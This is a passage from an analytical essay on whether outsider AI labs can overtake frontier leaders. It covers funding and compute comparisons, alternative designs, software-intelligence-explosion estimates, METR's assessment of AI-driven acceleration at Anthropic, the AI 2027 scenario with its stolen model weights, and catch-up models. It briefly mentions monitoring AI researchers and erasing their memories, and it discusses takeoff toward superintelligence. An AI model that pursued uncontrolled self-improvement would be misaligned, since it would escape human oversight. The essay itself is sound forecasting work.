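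### How AMI's resources compare

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Heise's *World model instead of LLM* reported that the company had only about a dozen employees at the time, and LeMagIT noted that it had no product or research results of its own.

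The sum is very large for a new company but small next to what frontier labs spend on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would use up AMI's money in less than ten days. If AMI spent all of it on compute in one year, that would be about a fiftieth of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

AMI has not yet had to show results from its funding. At a conference in September 2026, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research, and he later said it had no plans to announce products or a timetable. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* compares the secrecy in this field to hiding in a dark forest, because any visible success could attract competitors.

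Despite that caution, AMI intends to publish its findings and release much of its code, according to the trade publication VKTR. Openness may attract researchers, and outside developers can improve the code. But it would also save Google or OpenAI most of the work of copying a successful design.

### Other labs with unusual designs

Several other young companies have raised money for designs that differ from the leaders' language models.

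| Lab | Technical bet | Money raised | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | World models that represent three-dimensional space | $1 billion in early 2026 | Marble, which generates scenes that users can explore |
| General Intuition | Predicting the near future from video-game clips labelled with the players' actions | $133.7 million in its seed round | Demonstrations |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from the AI's own experience | About $1 billion in 2026 | None when it raised the money |
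| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | About $3 billion by April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |

The funding figures for World Labs and General Intuition come from De Witte's *World Models*, an essay that General Intuition's chief executive co-wrote. Fei-Fei Li, whose collection of labelled images helped start the deep learning era, founded World Labs. Marble is the most developed product in the group, but Cadena 3 judged it more a demonstration of the technology than a source of revenue. Neither company has shown a system that competes with the leading language models on general intellectual work.

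David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI that learns from human text will inherit the limits of human knowledge. They suggested that a system trained on what people believed 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits. In their view, an AI has to act in the world and learn from the results to go beyond what humans know.

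Silver has good evidence that this can work. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games a day. An experiment in biology or business may take months, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

Learning from experience can take a lot of computing power too. AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate practice games. The leading labs have also adopted part of the idea by training their reasoning models with reinforcement learning. If AGI turns out to need more learning from experience, they can add it to models that already have broad knowledge of the world, while Silver's company has to build that knowledge from scratch.

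Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling other products first. The company is harder to assess because he has not explained his method. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do, which suggests that he is looking for a way for models to learn more from fewer examples.

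Sutskever also disputed that his company was hopelessly short of compute. He said the larger labs use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. He added that researchers can prove a new idea without the largest computer. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and the transformer's inventors used no more than 64.

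Both examples support his point about discovery. They are less reassuring about what happens after a discovery, because the transformer became far more valuable when labs applied thousands of times as much compute to it.

The clearest recent example of a large performance difference at equal compute comes from robotics. Benaich reports that S1, a model from the company Skild, learned unfamiliar tasks from video demonstrations and scored 66 percent on the company's measure of success. A model that followed instructions in words, trained on the same data with the same compute, scored 9 percent. Skild chose both the test and the comparison, and the result concerns how best to instruct a robot. But it suggests that methods still matter a great deal in fields that have no standard design yet.

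### A tiny model on the ARC puzzles

A small model with an unusual design can already beat much larger ones on a narrow test. The best-known example comes from ARC, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

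In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model. It has 7 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes instead of writing out its reasoning in words. A small network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times.

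| Model | First version of ARC | Harder second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 5% |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 16% | 1% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 67% | 16% |

The tiny model beat two of the best-known large models of 2025, although Grok 4 was already ahead of it. The comparison also favoured it because Jolicoeur-Martineau had trained it on ARC-style puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. It could do nothing else without new training, while the large models could also write software and answer questions about medicine.

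Large models soon moved much further ahead. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90 percent on the first version of the benchmark and 54 percent on the second. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 had reached 85 percent on the second. Their developers achieved this by improving the reasoning models they were already building, without having to adopt the tiny model's architecture.

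The episode is good evidence that enormous gains in efficiency are possible on some problems, but it gives little reason to think they lead to a more capable general system. A narrow success can still help a small lab by persuading investors to fund a larger test. It also gives the leading labs a reason to look at the same weakness.

### Whether one dominant approach limits discovery

If nearly every lab develops the same design, a better one may go undiscovered. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents. It argues that major discoveries will come from varied agents working together, and that the industry focuses too much on producing the single best model.

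Their argument relies partly on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. On a hard problem, a solver can get stuck on an answer that no small change will improve. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck on the same answers, whereas members of a mixed group get stuck on different ones and can help each other find better answers. The theorem holds only under particular assumptions, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that it shows much less about diversity than people claim.

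Singer and Garzino Demo also make a historical case that does not depend on the theorem. For decades doctors disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. One influential study in 1954 appeared to rule out bacteria, and most researchers gave up on the idea. A few continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that eventually proved them right. Singer and Garzino Demo call the danger premature convergence, in which early success attracts everyone to one approach before the alternatives have had a fair test.

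Language models fit this description fairly well. A lab can use scaling laws to predict what it will gain by spending more on a larger transformer, but no comparable law exists for an untried design. Public rankings add to the pressure to stay with transformers, because a lab attracts customers and investors by topping them, not by building a promising design that scores badly.

But even if the field needs variety, it doesn't follow that any particular outsider will win. Suppose 20 labs each try a different design, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of finding something better than the transformer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰), but each lab still has a 95 percent chance of failing. A lab that succeeds may also not keep the advantage. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize for their ulcer discovery, but they didn't take over ulcer treatment, because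 doctors everywhere adopted what they had found.

A rich lab can also fund alternative designs itself. A leader could give five projects about as much money each as AMI raised for a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Google DeepMind already has world models and has experimented with language models that write whole passages at once instead of word by word. Rich companies can invest in outside labs too, as Nvidia has in AMI. If one of these projects succeeds, the leader can move its compute to the new design.

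Whether it would do so in time is less certain. Singer and Garzino Demo observe that in a single hierarchy, a cautious manager may stop a strange idea before anyone can develop it. Meta employed LeCun for twelve years and paid for the early work on JEPA, but it built its products on language models, and he left. Google likewise developed the transformer, but OpenAI made better use of it. A leader that can afford to fund every approach may still fail to back the right one, which gives an outsider some time.

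### What an overtaking design would need

An outsider with $1 billion a year for compute needs a design 50 times as efficient to match a leader with $50 billion. The outsider needs a smaller advantage if Sutskever is right that much of the leader's compute goes to things other than research and training. If only a fifth of the leader's spending went to research and training, the design would need to be 10 times as efficient.

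To overtake the leader rather than just match it, the outsider would need an even more efficient design. Mertens and colleagues estimate that leading by 60 percent to 50 on a test like MMLU-Pro takes about 3.3 times as much effective compute. For a lead of that size, the outsider's design would have to be about 33 times as efficient in the easier case and 165 times in the harder one. The transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, about 77 times, falls between the two. A jump of that size is possible, but only one like it has occurred since 2012.

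The gain also has to appear at a scale the outsider can afford, or the outsider will neither benefit from it nor know it exists. It has to extend to most kinds of intellectual work, which the Tiny Recursive Model's gain did not. And the outsider needs suitable training data, which is harder to get for a system that learns from physical experience than for one that learns from text.

These calculations would not apply if world models can do physical tasks that language models cannot do at any size, as LeCun expects. But a company that led in robotics could still trail in software or science. To overtake the leader in AGI, it would have to match language models in those areas too, perhaps by adding a language model to its own system.

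For an outsider, keeping the lead may be harder than taking it. Once the better-resourced lab understands the new design, it can retrain in a few months. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate an outsider would need almost three years to make up a fiftyfold disadvantage, even if the larger lab bought no more chips. The outsider would therefore have to keep its method secret for years or have a design that gains little from extra compute. Yudkowsky imagined something close to the second possibility in 2008, but transformers have gained a lot from extra compute.

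## 2025 to 2026: whether automated AI research lets the leader pull away

A follower that needs three months to copy a leader's method and retrain can stay fairly close while people do most of the research. Once AI systems do most of it, the leader's best model might build a better one within those three months. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, published two analyses of this possibility in March 2025.

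### How software could improve itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI can do every task in AI research and that the number of chips then stops growing. They define software as everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods, data and the tools around a model. If better software alone made progress accelerate, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

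Eth and Davidson expect research effort to jump at the start of automated research. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a lab that could train a frontier model in 2025 had enough chips to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies. By the time AI can do all the research, a lab may be able to run millions. The first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the thinking time needed would soon fall. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that it could then double every month or two.

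Automated AI research speeds up only if AI researchers multiply faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose a lab's chips can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this arithmetic gives infinite progress after eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop it first.

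Eth and Davidson express the difference between the two cases as a ratio:

r = number of times software doubles / number of times cumulative research effort doubles

Software counts as doubled when the same chips do twice as much useful research, because they run either twice as many AI researchers or better ones. If r is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles the software, which then supplies more than enough effort for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate, as with a k only slightly above 1 in Yudkowsky's version of the argument.

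### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can roughly estimate r from past human work by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort grew. Across many kinds of computer algorithm, the median became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r was roughly 4. Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields.

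| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's frontier models, and even there the plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. Their estimate is higher than most of Epoch AI's because Epoch's figures leave out both new capabilities and improvements made after initial training. They think including either one could as much as double r.

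Forethought's other analysis, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), is more cautious. It cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50 percent. Eventually r has to fall, because software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. Nobody knows whether r will still be above 1 when AI takes over the research.

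### What a three-month lag would cost

Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one always three months behind the other. The leader's advantage is then:

Leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(3 / number of months in which capability doubles)

Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable. The follower is three months behind in both cases, which illustrates Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas.

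In a software explosion the doubling time changes, so the disadvantage from a fixed lag depends on r. The table is for a case where the leader's first doubling takes a month, both labs have the same fixed amount of compute, and the follower starts three months later.

| r | Leader's advantage when the follower starts | Three months after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times |
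| 1.2 | 11 times | 55 times |
| 3 | The leader has already reached the limits of its chips | No further change until the follower catches up |

When r is 3, the leader's successive doublings take about 30, 19, 12 and 8 days, and the whole series takes less than 82 days, so a follower three months behind misses all of it. When r is 0.7, the leader gains a large early advantage that later shrinks. Both 0.7 and 1.2 are well within the uncertainty of the estimates, so the evidence on r cannot yet show whether a three-month lead would shrink or grow.

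Real progress could not be as abrupt as in the r = 3 case, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues note that a new frontier model takes about three months to train, which delays every round that needs one. Improvements made after training, such as better tools or fine-tuning, take much less time. The researchers therefore consider the takeoff of days or hours that Bostrom discussed very unlikely, but they still think an explosion could take only months.

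### The compute bottleneck

The estimates of r come from years when labs' compute was growing quickly, so they may not hold if compute is fixed. Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute experiments need. If software improved enough to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Labs can also often predict the results of large training runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little compute.

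There is some evidence that AI can choose experiments well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The argument that researchers can rely on small experiments is weaker, because the largest known gain, from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, grew with scale. Eth and Davidson accept that useful experiments may have to get larger as the frontier advances.

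A formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to combine research labour, whether human or AI, with the compute that tests ideas:

Rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55). For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above about 1.8 (1/0.55), well above the estimate of 1.2. But if each doubling of software also halves the compute an experiment needs, the lab can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold falls back to 1. The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly the compute needed per experiment falls.

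Data from real labs has not settled whether labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek over roughly a decade, and their answer depends on the version of their model. In one version labour can replace compute, but in another, which accounts for frontier experiments getting larger, the two are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

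A severe bottleneck would slow the leader's takeoff, so a follower with equal resources would lose less by being a few months behind. A follower with fewer chips would not benefit, because it would run into the same bottleneck sooner.

### Who gains from better chips and more factories

Software is only one way AI could speed up its own development. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and ask who would hold power in each.

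| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | Months, to train a model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months, to produce new chips | About 65% | Also the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
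| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years, to build a factory | About 80% | Also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

They expect the loops to start in this order and then reinforce one another. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent once AI improves both software and chip technology, and at about 90 percent once it also builds the factories. These rough guesses leave out regulation and war.

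The software loop is the most dangerous for a poorer rival. Whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can go through it fastest, so one company might pull far ahead before anyone could build another data centre. The other loops give a follower more time and more ways to compete. A leader that depends on chip factories in several countries has to share some of its power with the factories' owners.

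In one of Forethought's scenarios, better software multiplies effective compute by about a thousand within months, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Software progress then slows, and further improvement has to wait for new chips and factories. The leader would have a large advantage at first, but followers might have years to copy its software. A country that built factories faster than the leader's country could then overtake the leader with more compute, even if its AI design was no better.

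### How much research AI already does

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a follower three months behind could manage tasks of about 15 hours.

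These tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

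In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed tasks from its researchers' actual work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46 percent, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

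A model that manages 27-hour tasks in METR's tests might be expected to have a success rate well above 46 percent on a morning's work at OpenAI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. At the stricter standard of 80 percent success, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. But OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

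People at OpenAI still supply most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, says that researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on initial training had developed ideas together with an agent. OpenAI's next goal, according to its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), is to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

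### Has automation already put one lab further ahead?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up at the end of the period.

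Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The evaluators saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They said they were not confident in this conclusion, and they had changed their minds several times as they received more detailed data.

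Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for research. If Tadepalli is right, whether a rival can match part of Anthropic's gain depends on whether it can afford the chips.

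Other labs seem to have sped up less. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. iXBT puts OpenAI's recent progress at 16.4 index points a year, only 17 percent more than the 14 points that Epoch AI found for the frontier as a whole over a longer period. This could mean that Anthropic is starting to pull away, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still tied with Anthropic's best model in October.

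Followers further back have probably lost ground in capability, even though their lag in months has not grown. If the frontier now moves 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as it used to, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag represents as much progress as a lag of 130 to 177 days did before.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of compute and labour, doubts that self-improvement favours the leader at all. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower could then take GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9, gaining the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

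This differs from distillation because the follower uses the leader's model as a researcher. That would be especially useful to a lab with an unusual design, because an agent can write code and run experiments for an architecture different from its own. The lab's founders could come up with the idea, which agents are still bad at doing, and pay for agents to do much of the remaining work.

A poorly funded lab can afford agent labour at present, but keeping up will cost it more as agents do more of the research. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, a lab with 100 researchers would pay about $60 million over a year of 250 working days, a small part of the $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised. But the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used agents most each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At that rate the lab's annual bill would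 be $575 million, more than half of what AMI raised.

Whitfill's follower would still have to raise its own model to GPT-8's level before it could go further, because access to GPT-8 does not include its weights or the methods OpenAI used to train it. GPT-8 would probably help the follower get there faster than OpenAI did, but the follower would also need enough compute for the training runs.

A leader can also prevent this, most simply by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling either a weaker one or specialised models and products that the best model made. Labs already do this for at least part of a model's life. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came from models the company had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Three of them finished training between July and October.

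Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they are right, a rival using the older model would get only half the benefit. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with a lab moving only twice as fast. The advantage may also be brief, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its findings.

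Secrecy about methods also favors the leader. Anthropic told METR that it made its deletions to remove information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. A lab whose researchers are mostly AIs might find secrets easier to keep, because it can monitor everything they do and erase their memories.

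A leader can also sell its best model but limit each customer's usage. This would hardly affect someone who wants help with a report, but it would stop a rival from running thousands of AI researchers at once. The rival could use many accounts, as the Chinese labs allegedly did to distill Claude, but it would need far more of them to run a research programme than to collect a few billion tokens of answers.

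Having more compute helps the leader stay ahead even if everyone has the same model. By Greenblatt's formula, a leader with five times the research compute and the same number of human researchers makes software progress about twice as fast as its rival (5^0.45 = 2.06). Once AI does the research, five times the compute also runs five times as many AI researchers, so the leader makes progress five times as fast. Automation therefore makes a shortage of compute a bigger disadvantage and gives a small, talented staff less chance to make up for it.

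These replies are convincing for a leader that is well ahead and has plenty of money. They are weaker when several labs are almost level, because each depends on sales to pay for chips, and the follower needs only one of them to sell its best model. They also assume that nobody steals the model. A thief could run as many copies as its own chips allowed, without the leader's permission.

### The race in *AI 2027*

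*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a race in which such a theft happens. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company that the government helps by pooling the country's other AI developers and most of its chips. By mid-2027 OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's AI compute, American companies as a whole have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent.

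In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 has roughly tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, the leading lab. The theft gives its Chinese rival DeepCent an equally good AI researcher, but DeepCent can run fewer copies and test fewer ideas because it has half of OpenBrain's compute. OpenBrain uses its own copies to develop Agent-3 and Agent-4, and DeepCent stays a few months behind. By September, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lag would represent more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

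The theft brings the follower closer but does not put it ahead, because the leader still has more compute. In one of the scenario's two endings, the US government increases that advantage by transferring other American companies' compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of compute from 20 to 50 percent and lets it slow down to make its AI safer.

The assumed compute shares are close to Bogaart and colleagues' figures for the United States and China, but the theft remains hypothetical. *AI 2027* barely addresses an outsider with a different design, since the most important new architecture in the story comes from OpenBrain's own AIs.

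Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have revised its timing in both directions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. In the original scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, so a three-month lag would cover about a sixth of it instead of a quarter.

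Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier, reporting in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a lab would choose to keep over its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again after adding evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers.

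METR's findings at Anthropic caused a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that, if METR is right, AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless labs or governments deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

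This forecast depends heavily on one company's estimate and on what share of the speed-up came from AI. If Tadepalli's lower share is correct, actual progress may not have caught up with the scenario at all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, even though he thinks METR's findings should have surprised nobody. Naam thinks OpenAI's records of real work point to a considerably later date. That would give followers more rounds of copying and retraining before the leader's AI could do without human researchers.

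## 2026: models of when a lead grows and when it closes

A follower narrows the gap by copying the leader, while the leader widens it through its own research. Two models from 2026 determine which effect is stronger. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models rival countries, one of which learns from the other. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February by the research organisation RAND, models rival economies that also reinvest what they earn from AI. Neither is about labs, but Gan's basic equation applies equally well to two labs.

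### Why a richer leader need not keep pulling away

Call the capability gap G. The leader's progress widens it at speed v. The follower narrows it through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share d of the gap each year. In the simplest version of the model these numbers are constant:

Rate of change of the gap = v − a − dG

Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit of capability a year, the follower's own research adds 0.4 units, and d is 0.5 per year. When the gap is 1 unit, copying adds 0.5 and the follower advances by 0.9 a year, slightly too slowly to keep up. When the gap is 2 units, copying adds 1 and the follower gains on the leader. The gap stops changing when copying exactly makes up the difference in research speed (dG = v − a):

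Steady gap = (v − a) / d = (1 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 1.2

The gap settles at the same size wherever it starts, so an initial lead of 0.3 units grows and one of 3 units shrinks. A growing lead therefore doesn't prove that the leader will keep pulling away.

If the leader gets richer and doubles its speed, the gap grows to 3.2 units and then stops growing. Both labs then move at the same speed, so the follower's lag in time is the gap divided by that speed. The lag rises proportionally less than the gap, from 1.2 years in the original example to 1.6, and it stays below 1/d, or two years, however fast the leader becomes. This fits the record of open-weight models, whose lag has shown no clear trend while the leaders' spending multiplied. But two labs that followed the same path a few months apart would produce the same record without any copying.

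### How long a follower needs to catch up

If the leader stops, v is zero and the gap shrinks at a + dG. Starting from a gap of G₀, it is G(t) = (G₀ + a/d)e^(−dt) − a/d after t years. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

Catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG₀/a) = 2 × ln(2.5) ≈ 1.8 years

The follower is 1.2 years behind but needs 1.8 years to catch up, because it gains less from copying as it gets closer to the leader. Its rate of progress starts at 1 unit a year, 0.6 of which comes from copying, and falls to 0.4 by the end.

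Two followers with the same lag can therefore pose very different threats. The follower in Gan's model needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag because it relies mostly on diffusion. A follower that stayed six months behind entirely through its own research would need only six months. With as much compute as the leader and no copying, it would need 4.4 months.

Outsiders can measure a follower's lag much more easily than the share of its progress that comes from copying. Gan infers that share from other people's judgements about the lag and the catch-up time. If catch-up takes 12 months, the constant-speed formula implies that copying accounts for 94 percent of the follower's progress when the lag is four months, but only 58 percent when it is eight.

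The share also affects which defences work. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up as AI improves, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. These figures don't include the cost of either measure.

### Overtaking takes faster research

When the two are level, the gap G is zero and changes at v − a, so the follower moves ahead only if its own research is faster than the leader's. In the example, the follower would have to raise its research speed from 0.4 to more than 1.

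Copying can still help the follower catch up sooner. If the follower raised its research speed to 1.25, it would close the gap of 1.2 units in about two and a half years with copying, compared with almost five without it.

The equation is less reliable after the follower overtakes the leader, because Gan does not let the former leader copy the new one. The new leader's lead would therefore grow by 0.25 units a year forever. If the former leader copied at the same rate as the follower had, the new lead would settle at 0.5 units.

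A leader can also lose its place by slowing down, but in Gan's calibrated example it would have to slow down a great deal. The follower's own research achieves only what the leader could achieve with 1.7 percent of its compute, so the leader could cut the share of its compute devoted to capability research from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent and stay ahead indefinitely. If the leader cut that share to 0.5 percent, the follower would pass it after about 20 months.

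The three leading labs are much more evenly matched than that. If their research speeds are close, the steady gap between them is small, and a modest improvement at one lab can change the order, which is roughly what has happened since 2023.

### When a lead makes the leader faster

So far the leader's speed has not depended on the size of its lead, as it would if the lead brought in money for more chips. As an illustration that goes beyond Gan's model, suppose each unit of lead adds k to the leader's speed:

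Rate of change of the gap = v − a + (k − d)G

If k is smaller than d, the gap settles at (v − a)/(d − k). If k is larger than d, each unit of lead adds more to the leader's speed than copying adds to the follower's, and the gap grows without limit. The table uses the same numbers as before and starts from a gap of 1.2.

| k | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Stays at 1.2 |
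| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | Settles at 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.2 | Settles at 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.2 | Grows by 0.6 a year |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 13.6 | Grows faster and faster |

After two years, a lead that will eventually stop growing (k = 0.4) looks much like one that will grow indefinitely (k = 0.6). With noisy benchmarks, a follower could hardly tell them apart.

The parameter k measures only the extra speed a lab gains from being ahead of a rival. It differs from the software feedback ratio, which is used to test for a software explosion and concerns whether a lab's progress accelerates at all.

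### RAND's model of two economies

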